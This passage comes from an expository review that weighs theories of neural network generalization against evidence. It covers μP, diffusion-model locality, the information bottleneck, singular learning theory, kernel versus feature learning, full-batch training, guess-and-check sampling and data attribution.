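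The claim that engineers could have found μP by trial and error is less convincing. Tuning only the overall learning rate would not have revealed it, because a transformer of width 8,192 performed worse under the standard scaling than under μP, even at its best learning rate. Engineers would have had to find separate exponents for the starting weights and learning rates of the input, hidden and output layers. They could do this, but they would need a reason to try.

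The success supports the view, shared by the mean-field limit, that wide networks should learn features in every layer. It counts against using the kernel limit as a guide to training large models, because the best settings do not transfer under that limit's scaling. But the success is weak evidence for the mean-field equations for the density of neurons, because the scaling argument needs only the size of each layer's update. The argument also concerns how well a network trains and doesn't explain why it generalizes.

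### Predicting individual generated images

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. In training, a computer mixes pictures with random noise and adjusts a network to estimate the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the network's estimates.

For a finite training set, the best possible estimate has an exact formula. Write φ for the noisy picture, φᵢ for training picture i and ᾱ for a number that falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases. The formula pulls φ in the direction

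Σ Wᵢ (√ᾱ φᵢ − φ) / (1 − ᾱ)

The weight Wᵢ is the probability that φ came from training picture i. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the process ends at a copy of a training picture. A network that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data, but real diffusion models produce new pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, proposed that convolutional networks miss the perfect solution in a predictable way. Such a network estimates the noise in each pixel from a small patch around it, and it treats patches alike wherever they lie in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best estimate under these two restrictions. Their formula is almost the same as the one for the perfect solution, but it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the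 training pictures and moves the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the patches that match. The formula can generate pictures without a trained network.

Suppose the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white picture, and the starting noise is slightly brighter on the left. The perfect estimate is based on comparing the whole picture with both examples, so the final picture is all black or all white. Under the two restrictions, pixels on the left are in mostly bright patches and become white, while those on the right become black. This produces a half-white, half-black picture that is not in the training set. With realistic data, the result is a mosaic of training patches.

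Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained networks, and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They used 100 samples for each network. The table gives the median r², the squared correlation between predicted and actual pixel values, together with the r² for the perfect estimate, which only copies training pictures:

| Network | Dataset | Formula with patches | Copying training pictures |
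|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| UNet with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

A prediction of every pixel in a new picture is far more specific than a prediction of average error. The results on clothing and digits are less impressive than they look, because copying a training picture already gives a fairly high r². CIFAR-10 and the faces are better tests.

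The formula's only adjustable part is the patch size at each step, which Kamb and Ganguli set by comparing the formula's estimates with the trained network's on separate samples. The best patch started large and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels. They had no way to predict these sizes in advance, but one patch size per step is still a small adjustment compared with the thousands of pixel values in each of 100 pictures.

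They also had some choice between versions of the theory. For the UNet on faces, a version that uses each pixel's position in the picture did better (0.90 against 0.85), and they reported it as the best match. Faces in this dataset are aligned, so position is informative, but this explanation came after the comparison.

The test on the network with attention involved less adjustment. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, which violates the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli used a network that others had trained and kept the patch sizes from their own ResNet. The formula still predicted the network's pictures better than copying did in 95% of cases. The theory also reproduces a flaw that they did not use to build it. Diffusion models often draw trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels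 wide, so the number of limbs in one part of the picture cannot affect what is drawn in another.

### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attributed locality to the convolutional architecture. Each output of the ResNet depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, so its architecture does force it to be local. But the UNet's outputs can depend on the whole image, so its architecture does not.

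*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 work by Lukoianov and colleagues that points to the data instead. They used the Wiener filter, which gives the best linear estimate of a clean picture from a noisy one. For each component of a picture, the filter multiplies the noisy value by P/(P + σ²), where P is the component's variance across the training pictures and σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is 1, the filter keeps 80% of a component with P = 4 and 9% of one with P = 0.1.

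The Wiener filter, which has no architectural restriction, is local for natural photographs but not for aligned faces, and trained networks follow the same pattern. Lukoianov and colleagues also imperceptibly edited the pixel statistics of the training pictures, and the networks' locality changed, which is good evidence that locality comes at least partly from the data.

The Wiener filter also predicted the networks' pictures better than recent theories based on the exact formula. A high r² on its own is weaker support for the patch theory than it first appeared, because a linear filter that uses only the correlations between pixels does very well too. Adding the locality of the data to the patch formula gave the most accurate predictions so far.

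Kamb and Ganguli had to fit their patch sizes, but it may also be possible to predict them from the data. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) argues that a local estimate should use a length that matches the scale of the picture's spectrum. If the variance at spatial frequency k falls as 1/k², roughly as in natural photographs, the Wiener filter shrinks without changing shape as the noise falls. Noise that is ten times weaker then calls for a patch a tenth as wide, which explains why the patches shrink.

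The theory of diffusion models is closest to the implicit bias account, because it explains which solution a network reaches when the data allow several, but it does not belong to any of the five accounts. It assumes that training finds the best estimate available under certain restrictions and derives the generated images from that, without following the path of gradient descent. Its success therefore supports this derivation but gives no direct support to any of the five accounts. It does suggest that theories that include the structure of the data can predict much more than theories that leave it out.

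### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is the idea that a good internal representation keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards everything else about the input. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek formulated it in 1999 in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to make the bold claim that a network first fits the labels quickly, then goes through a much longer compression phase in which its layers lose information about the input. They attributed this phase to the random noise in stochastic gradient descent and argued that compression is what makes networks generalize.

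Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed the two phases in small networks with 12 binary inputs, which allow only 4,096 input patterns. The neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. They built their explanation around the observed phases, so the observation was not a risky prediction. They took a risk by extending it to other networks and naming a cause.

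Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested these claims in 2018, and all of them failed in some cases:

- ReLU networks mostly showed no compression phase, although they generalized about as well as tanh networks.
- Tanh networks compressed even when each step used the whole dataset, so the noise in stochastic gradient descent could not be the cause.
- In deep linear networks, for which the information has an exact formula, some networks generalized well without compressing.

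A single neuron shows how the choice of function can create the effect. Take eight equally likely inputs, ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and ±0.7, and a weight w that grows during training. If the bins are 0.2 wide, the estimated information about the input is:

| Weight w | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(wx) | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1.8 bits | 1 bit |
| ReLU(wx) | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

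As the weight grows, the estimate for tanh rises and then falls, because a large weight pushes nearly all outputs into the first or last bin. But the true information is 3 bits at every weight, since each input still has its own output. For ReLU, it is always 2 bits, because all four negative inputs become zero.

Tishby objected that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information in ReLU networks badly. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the range of a neuron's outputs and found compression in some ReLU networks. The amount of compression varied widely between random initializations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. The same year, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that in a deterministic network with continuous inputs and typical nonlinearities, the true information is infinite or constant, so it cannot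 fall during training. They concluded that the binned estimate measures how tightly a layer's responses cluster.

A defender can blame any failure on the estimator, which is an example of Duhem's problem, but this does not save the claim about noise. Saxe and colleagues used the same estimator on tanh networks trained with and without random batches and found compression in both. If the estimator is good, noise isn't necessary for compression, and if it is bad, the original evidence for a compression phase is lost too.

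The weaker claim that responses to similar inputs often cluster as training goes on still stands. The failure does not count against the compression account, which concerns the length of a description of the whole network, not the information in its layers.

### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

If the loss and learning coefficient λ of two regions of parameter space were known, singular learning theory could predict when the posterior moves from one to the other. If the second region's loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 2, the move should come at about 19,800 training examples. If its λ is higher by 2.4, that rises to about 24,200. Such a prediction could easily fail, so success would be strong evidence for the theory.

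Zhongtian Chen and colleagues came closest to this in 2023, using a small model that Anthropic researchers had devised to study how networks store many features in few dimensions. The model compresses several features into two dimensions and is trained to recover them. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the loss and found that arrangements with features at the corners of a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient is zero. They argued that the λ of each polygon determines when the posterior moves from one to another. In experiments, gradient descent also lingered near these polygons and moved to arrangements with lower loss and higher λ.

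The formula gave the loss of each polygon without relying on any training run, so the list of possible stages was a real prediction about the model. Chen and colleagues conjectured that training follows a similar order to the posterior, so the link to gradient descent was not a prediction of the same kind. The rise in λ is also a weak test, because other accounts predict that networks learn simple solutions first, as deep linear networks do.

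Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for such stages in two transformers in 2024. One was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, and the other learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated λ throughout training, placed the boundaries between stages where the estimate levelled off, and compared the stages with changes in the networks' behaviour and internal mechanisms. In the language model, for instance, the stages coincided with learning which words tend to follow one another and, later, with the formation of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

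The rule for placing boundaries used only the estimate of λ, which guards against one kind of hindsight bias. But the theory did not predict the number or timing of the boundaries, or which abilities would appear in each stage. Other researchers had already reported that induction heads form abruptly. The match is therefore evidence only that λ detects changes inside the network.

In some stages the estimated λ fell while the loss also fell, a change that cannot happen in the posterior as the number of examples grows. If gradient descent had to follow the same order as the posterior, these stages would refute the theory. Its defenders can reply that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. This is probably right, but then the stages in which λ rose confirm the theory much less than they seem to.

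Liam Carroll and colleagues ran a better-targeted test in 2025. Transformers trained on a moderately varied set of regression problems first adopt a general method and later switch to one specialised for the problems in their training set. Carroll and colleagues explained the switch as a trade between loss and complexity, in which the specialised solution has lower loss and higher λ. They then estimated λ and found the difference they expected. The switch was already known when they explained it, but the λ estimates could have contradicted their explanation. Neither this test nor the earlier ones used quantities measured before a transition to predict when it would happen.

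## Experiments that separate the theories

A theory of neural networks rarely yields a prediction on its own. To calculate a test error from the kernel limit, a researcher also has to assume that the network is wide enough, the learning rate small enough and training long enough. If the measured error differs from the calculated one, any of these assumptions could be wrong instead of the theory. This is Duhem's problem, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906.

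### Duhem's problem and how to limit it

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. Some astronomers also explained the drift of Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and in this case the error was in Newton's theory.

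How much a failed prediction damages a theory depends on how sure we are of the assumptions behind the prediction. Suppose a researcher gives a theory a 60% chance of being true, and gives a 90% chance to the separate assumption that the network is wide enough. If both are true, the prediction cannot fail; otherwise, it fails half the time. A failure then lowers the theory's probability to 13% but the assumption's only to 78%. If the assumption had started at 50%, the same failure would have lowered the theory's probability only to 43%. It therefore helps to check the assumptions separately, as Woodworth and colleagues did when they measured whether the gradients behind the tangent kernel had changed during training.

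An experiment can separate two theories only if both apply to the same network and imply different results for the same measurement. Some of the best-known observations don't meet this condition. Networks that fit noisy labels exactly still do well on new data, but so do the kernel machines of Belkin and colleagues, so the observation can't be used to choose between theories based on fixed features and theories based on learned ones. Belkin and colleagues' comparison of two kernels does rule out one explanation, that how easily a kernel machine memorizes noise determines how well it generalizes. Machines with a Gaussian kernel needed far more computation to fit random labels than machines with a Laplacian kernel, yet both did about equally well on new data.

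Unlike astronomers, researchers who study neural networks can also repeat the process they study with one ingredient removed. Simon and colleagues call deep learning experiments unusually easy to design and replicate. Researchers have removed feature learning, the noise of stochastic gradient descent, and gradient descent itself.

### Fixed kernels and targets with few relevant directions

In the kernel limit, features stay fixed during training. To test whether learned features matter, theorists choose tasks on which fixed features should do badly, usually targets that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. A single-index target has the form g(u · x), so it depends only on the component of x along one unknown direction u. A multi-index target depends on several such directions. A network can turn its neurons towards the relevant directions during training, but a fixed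 kernel can't adapt in this way, and if the inputs vary equally in all directions, nothing in the input distribution makes it favour the relevant ones.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, calculated how many examples a kernel needs. Their inputs have d coordinates, of which the target depends on d₀, and the variance along the relevant coordinates is r² times the variance along the others. For smooth kernels that do not change when all inputs rotate together, learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples, where

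d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

This effective dimension measures how many directions the kernel has to search. With 1,024 coordinates, 16 of them relevant, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 | about 2 million |
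| 64 | 16 | 256 | about 4,000 |

In the first row, the kernel cannot feasibly learn a degree-3 target. In the last row, it does as well as it would if restricted to the 16 coordinates that matter. Ghorbani and colleagues also cite a proof that a network with one hidden neuron can learn a single-neuron target from about d log d examples, or roughly 7,000 when d is 1,000. The corresponding kernel method's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

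This result explains why earlier comparisons disagreed. Kernels came close to networks on some image datasets because photographs vary mostly in their coarse features, which also mostly determine the labels. If this explanation is right, adding noise to the fine detail should hurt kernels more than networks, because it spreads the images' variation over more directions. Ghorbani and colleagues added this noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Without noise, two-layer networks and kernels were about equally accurate. As the noise grew, the kernels lost accuracy rapidly and the networks lost much less.

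They also made the opposite change, replacing the coarse part of the images with matching random noise so that only the fine detail could reveal the label. Kernels again deteriorated faster than the networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the comparison was between a convolutional network and its own kernel. This is much better evidence than a single accuracy gap, because the theory implied which changes to the data would widen the gap. However, the networks also did worse when the inputs varied more evenly, and Ghorbani and colleagues left this result for further study.

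A lower bound for kernels shows only that kernels need many examples. To complete the separation, somebody has to prove that gradient descent on a network needs fewer. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, did this for polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions, with Gaussian inputs. Their two-layer network needs about

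d²r + drᵖ

examples, compared with dᵖ in the kernel regime. With 1,000 inputs, 5 relevant directions and degree 4, that is about 5.6 million examples against a trillion. Their proof also implies that the learned features are reusable. For a new target that depends on the same directions, retraining only the last layer takes about rᵖ examples, or 625, however many inputs there are.

The training procedure in this proof differs from ordinary practice. It first subtracts the part of the labels that a linear function can predict, then takes one large step on the first layer, draws new random biases, and finally trains only the second layer with weight decay. The proof also requires the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over all inputs, to span all r directions. Damian and colleagues showed that without this condition, any network trained by gradient descent seems to need at least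 d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials of one direction, although the last step of their argument is heuristic.

### Staircases and parities

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz went further and asked which targets a feature-learning network can learn cheaply. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), they considered inputs of d coordinates that are each 1 or −1, and two targets that depend on three of them:

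h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The first target, h₁, is a parity, so its sign shows whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Any linear method, meaning one that adjusts only the coefficients of features fixed in advance, needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. A two-layer network in the mean-field regime, trained by stochastic gradient descent on each example once, learns h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but that many is not enough for it to learn h₁.

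The difference arises because the network can find the relevant inputs of h₂ one at a time. When the weights start near zero, a neuron's weight on an input grows only if that input correlates with the label. The label h₂ correlates with z₁, because z₁ is one of its terms, so neurons begin to respond to z₁. The label does not correlate with z₂ alone, but it correlates with the product z₁z₂, so neurons that already respond to z₁ can begin to respond to z₂. The network then finds z₃ in the same way. The label h₁ correlates with no single input and no product of two inputs, so the weights do not begin to grow.

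Abbe and colleagues generalized this into a condition they call the merged-staircase property, which holds when the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. They proved that the condition is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to d in this regime, and sufficient apart from rare special cases.

The pair h₁ and h₂ also separates accounts based on training from accounts based on short descriptions. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 166 million ways to choose the three inputs of h₁, so 28 bits are enough to name them. Naming those of h₂ takes 30 bits because their order also matters. A learner that tried every triple could identify the parity with 99% confidence from 34 examples. The two targets are about equally simple, with the parity slightly simpler, yet one of them is far harder for the network to learn. A supporter of the compression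 account can reply that it explains why a short solution generalizes once training has found it, but the account then does not predict which tasks networks learn.

Later work has narrowed the gap between the number of examples networks need and the minimum any method needs, which is proportional to d. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can learn many polynomials of a few directions from about d Gaussian examples, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. They call the earlier rates, including d², suboptimal. In their proof, the first layer must train for an intermediate time. If it stops too early, noise from the small sample remains, and if it continues too long, all neurons align with the strongest direction and lose the others. They train the two layers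 in separate stages, so this is also not ordinary practice.

They also point out that the choice of loss can act like a transformation of the labels before training. With Gaussian inputs, the average second derivatives of the parity x₁x₂x₃ are all zero, so the condition of Damian and colleagues fails. But the squared label x₁²x₂²x₃² has nonzero average second derivatives in all three directions, so a suitable transformation makes the directions detectable. With inputs of 1 and −1, the squared parity always equals 1 and gives no information about the directions. The difficulty of a parity therefore depends on the input distribution as well as on the network, and failure to learn one does not by itself refute the claim that networks learn features efficiently.

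### Training without gradient noise

Many researchers have credited generalization to the noise that small batches add to each step of stochastic gradient descent. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the noise by computing every step from all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and changed the procedure in stages:

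| Training | Passes through the data | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 images | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's size | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and a higher learning rate added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
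| Stronger gradient penalty | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The 20-point drop in the second row does not measure the effect of noise alone, because full-batch training with those settings also makes 390 times fewer updates. Training longer and limiting the gradient to keep training stable recovered more than 18 of the 20 points. Simple kinds of artificial noise did not work as well as small batches. Adding random noise to the full gradient gave 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors gave 79.25%.

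The gradient penalty recovered the remaining two points. Earlier theorists had calculated that stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4K) Σ |∇L_k(θ)|²

where L_k is the loss on the k-th of K batches. The added term favours places where the gradient of every batch is small, as well as their average. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images that they never reshuffled. The same penalty raised the accuracy of ordinary small-batch training only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which supports their view that small batches already supply its benefit.

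These runs still had one source of randomness, because the computer altered each image at random on every pass. Geiping and colleagues therefore prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed collection. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for small batches on the same collection. Full-batch training also matched or exceeded small-batch training on deeper versions of the network and on a different design, DenseNet, without new tuning.

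The experiment refutes the claim that good generalization requires random batches, at least for image networks of this kind. It does not refute implicit bias, since the penalty copies the bias that theorists had attributed to small batches, and gradient descent has biases of its own. A defender of the Bayesian picture can also note that the starting weights were still random. But the results weaken the argument that noisy gradients make training behave like sampling from a posterior, because training without the noise works about as well.

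Batch noise matters even less when training uses each example only once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes on image and language data in this setting and found that small batches gave no advantage through implicit bias. Their benefit was that each update took less computation. Theories that attribute generalization to batch noise therefore have difficulty explaining single-pass training.

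### Guessing weights until they fit

A more radical experiment removes gradient descent altogether. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers believe that the implicit bias of the training algorithm is a key factor in how well networks generalize. The rival volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that do not, so almost any fair way of choosing a setting would find one that generalizes well. A procedure called guess and check tests this directly by drawing random weights until the network fits the training data.

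In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by guess and check generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better with this method. Guess and check is feasible only for tiny datasets. A network that gave random answers to two-class problems would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. Labels that follow a pattern take fewer guesses to fit, but the number still rises steeply with the number of examples, so nobody can run the method on all of CIFAR-10.

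Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein replied in 2024 that the protocol of Chiang and colleagues was confounded. Peleg and Hein varied width and depth separately and found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Extra width improved generalization under gradient descent but not under guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the training procedure. Extra depth made both methods generalize worse. They were cautious about this last result because deeper networks usually generalize better in practice.

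Because the two sets of experiments disagreed, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied matrix factorization, a model in which they could prove the answer (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, 2025). In this model, the learner represents an unknown table of numbers as a product of weight matrices and must recover the whole table from a limited set of measurements. They assumed the true table has low rank, meaning a few underlying patterns generate it.

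They proved that widening the weight matrices makes guess and check worse, until the fitted guesses are no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. The case of two factors and no nonlinearity shows why. Each entry of the product matrix is a sum, over all hidden units, of one random number times another. With many units, the entries become independent Gaussian variables, so a guess that matches some entries carries no information about the rest. The theorem also covers nonlinearities such as tanh, for which σ(−x) = −σ(x), but not ReLU. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well in such models, so this was, to their knowledge, the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

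Adding depth has the opposite effect from adding width. For linear factorizations with rescaled Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves as layers are added and eventually generalizes perfectly. A long product of random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so it is close to rank one, and a few of its entries reveal a great deal about the rest. For example, if the top row of a rank-one table is 1 and 2 and the second row begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth, while guess and check improved with depth and deteriorated with width.

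The model supports Peleg and Hein's result on width but contradicts their tentative result on depth. Its bias towards rank one helps only when the true table has that structure, and real networks have nonlinearities and are trained on different tasks. Still, the model refutes the general form of the volume hypothesis, because in wide factorizations most solutions that fit the data do not generalize.

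Fan and colleagues tested the hypothesis indirectly, by comparing the sizes of low-loss regions. They trained some networks on correct examples plus extra ones with wrong labels. These networks fitted the correct examples but did badly on new data, and they usually lay in much smaller regions than networks trained on the correct examples alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the difference was noticeable even when the wrong examples made up only about 3% of the training set. However, the method measures only the region around a single solution. Many small regions could have a greater combined size than one large region, and Fan and colleagues suggest this may be why their results were less clear for modular arithmetic and for a small two-dimensional problem.

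### Why a random solution might generalize

There is a short argument that guess and check can work. Suppose that randomly drawn weights compute the target function with probability p. A guess that computes the target always fits the examples. As in the counting argument for short descriptions, a function with an error above 10% fits n independent examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so on average at most a fraction 0.9ⁿ of all guesses have an error above 10% and still fit. If p is 10⁻³⁰, then with 700 examples, fewer than 1% of the guesses that fit have an error above 10%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

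In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues calculated p for networks whose weights take only finitely many values, assuming that a small network computes the target. A large network can contain the small one if the small network's neurons ignore all the others. This fixes only a fraction of the large network's weights, so a great many large networks compute the same function.

A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has about 10 million weights, and embedding a 10-layer network with 10 neurons per layer fixes about 100,000 of them. If each weight is drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1, the probability p that the large network computes the same function as the small one is at least about 3^(−100,000). About a million examples are then enough to learn that function with an error of around 10%, while a bound that counts all the weights would require about 100 million. But image networks with millions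 of weights learn from only 50,000 examples, and nobody knows how small a network could produce the labels of real photographs.

With continuous weights, the chance of copying a small network exactly is zero, but Madhow and Wang (2026) showed in *Deep lifts* that small changes to the copied weights barely change the output, so approximate copies fill a region with positive volume. For a small network of width w and depth d inside one of width W and depth D, they proved that the error of a randomly chosen solution is at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithms and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The learner does not need to know the size of the small network.

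Their second main result covers wrong labels, which earlier proofs had handled only for restricted networks. If an adversary changes a fraction ε of the labels by a bounded amount, the error is at most about Wε in a suitable limit. The factor W makes this guarantee weak. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1% of the labels changed, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Madhow and Wang also say their random learner is infeasible to run, so its value is theoretical. It isolates the part of generalization that does not depend on the optimizer, and the bound grows with width, which fits the finding that guessing does not benefit from wider networks.

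### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

Guess and check samples from a Bayesian posterior, because it draws random weights from a prior and keeps only those that fit the training data. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared this posterior with ordinary training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained the same network many times from different random starts and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set occurred. They then estimated each pattern's probability under the posterior using a Gaussian process, an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

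Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of an optimizer such as stochastic gradient descent reaching a particular function that fits the training data was strongly correlated with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. The posterior strongly favoured simple functions with low error. They concluded that the way parameters map to functions is the main reason networks with surplus parameters generalize, and that the optimizer makes a smaller difference, which depends on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

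This result is compatible with the calculation for a very wide ReLU network in which the posterior's average output at a new input is 0.32 and gradient flow's is 0.16. Both outputs are positive, so a classifier would give the input the same label, and Mingard and colleagues compared patterns of labels, which hide such differences. Their result therefore supports using the posterior to predict a classifier's labels, but offers little support for using it to predict numerical outputs. The test also assumes that the Gaussian process approximates the posterior well, so if the estimated posterior had disagreed with training, the disagreement could have come from the approximation.

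Parity targets would be a more demanding comparison. A small ReLU network can compute the parity h₁, so Madhow and Wang's theorem implies that, in a network of fixed size, random solutions learn it from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. Abbe and colleagues proved that a number proportional to d is not enough for single-pass gradient training in the mean-field regime. These results concern different networks and scales, but they suggest that the posterior and gradient descent could behave differently on such a task. If they do, the posterior would not approximate training well there at any batch size.

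The table sets the predictions of the five accounts beside the results. "None" means that the account makes no prediction without a further assumption.

| | Targets with few relevant directions | Training without batch noise | Guessing weights until they fit | Training compared with Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | About dᵖ examples for degree p when inputs vary equally in all directions | No loss of accuracy, since both methods reach the same fit | On average, regression with a related kernel | Similar results, with different numerical outputs |
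| Mean-field limit | Far fewer examples, if the target forms a staircase | Little change, if steps are small | None | None |
| Implicit bias | Fewer examples, if the bias favours sparse solutions | A loss, if the bias comes from noise | Worse than gradient descent | Differences that depend on the optimizer |
| Singular learning theory | None until someone calculates λ | None | Good generalization where λ is low | Agreement, if the theory is to explain ordinary training |
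| Compression account | Few examples, for parities and staircases alike | None | Good generalization if random weights often produce the target | None |
| What researchers found | Networks need about d to d² examples in the proven cases, and single-pass training struggles with parities | 95.68% accuracy, compared with 95.70% | Mixed results on small tasks; provably worse than gradient descent in wide matrix factorizations | Strongly correlated probabilities, with smaller differences due to the optimizer |
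| Remaining escape routes | Real inputs vary mostly in the relevant directions, which helps kernels; the proofs use modified training | The added penalty copies the bias of small batches; random starting weights remain | Datasets are tiny; the theorem on width does not cover ReLU | The comparison used labels instead of outputs, and an approximate posterior |

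## Fruitfulness for research and practice

Scientists also judge a theory by the discoveries and further research it leads to. Kuhn called a theory fruitful if it leads to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships among known ones. McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, gave a fuller account of this quality, which he called fertility. A fertile theory makes predictions beyond the facts it was meant to explain. More important, in McMullin's view, it gives scientists ideas for overcoming anomalies and extending the theory, much as a metaphor does in literature. Scientists can judge this ability only over a long time.

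Practical usefulness differs from fruitfulness for research. McMullin considers a doctor deciding whether to give a possibly toxic drug to a patient whom nothing else can save. The threat to the patient's life matters to the decision but has no bearing on whether the drug is toxic for that patient. He concludes that the harms and benefits of applying a theory are irrelevant to judging the theory itself.

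It is less obvious why fruitfulness should be evidence that a theory is true. The course notes *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011) contain the objection that Kuhn never connects his values with truth, so his account would apply equally well to a cult with stable values and lively doctrinal debates. McMullin answers that scientists learned from centuries of experience that insisting on fruitfulness makes accurate theories more likely in the long run. Theories of neural networks have no such record yet, since the neural tangent kernel dates only from 2018.

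### Whether a working method supports the theory behind it

*Do the Successes of Technology Evidence the Truth of Theories?* (1995) begins with the tempting view that technology tests theories. On this view, a growing record of successes counts for a theory, and a failure that nobody can explain or repair counts against it. For example, engineers use electromagnetic theory to calculate that a radio antenna for a 100 MHz signal should be about 1.5 metres long, and an antenna of that length would work badly if the theory were wrong.

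But a false theory can lead to a correct and useful result. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot correctly worked out that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works, even though he wrongly treated heat as a fluid that is never created or destroyed.

Like a successful prediction, a method that works is stronger evidence for a theory if the method would be unlikely to work were the theory false. Suppose a method would work 90% of the time if the theory were true. If engineers can adjust the method until it works, it might also work 75% of the time if the theory were false, so success multiplies the odds of the theory by only 1.2. If the theory fixes every setting in advance and the method would work 10% of the time if the theory were false, success multiplies the odds by 9. Diaz-Rodriguez makes the related point that a higher benchmark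 score is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it, especially when several changes affect the score at once.

### Data attribution and the kernel limit

Data attribution traces a model's output back to individual training examples. One way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but this is far too slow to do for every example in a large dataset. A more efficient method, called datamodels, fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its training set, but it still requires training many models on random subsets of the data.

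For a linear model, a formula gives the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Take a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, and squared loss. Removing example i lowers the output at x by

(x xᵢ / S) × rᵢ / (1 − xᵢ²/S)

where S is the sum of the squared training inputs and rᵢ is the label of example i minus the model's output for it. With the training examples (1, 1) and (2, 3), the best weight is 1.4. For the second example, rᵢ is 0.2 and S is 5, so the formula gives a drop of 0.4 at x = 1. Training on the first example alone does give a weight of 1.

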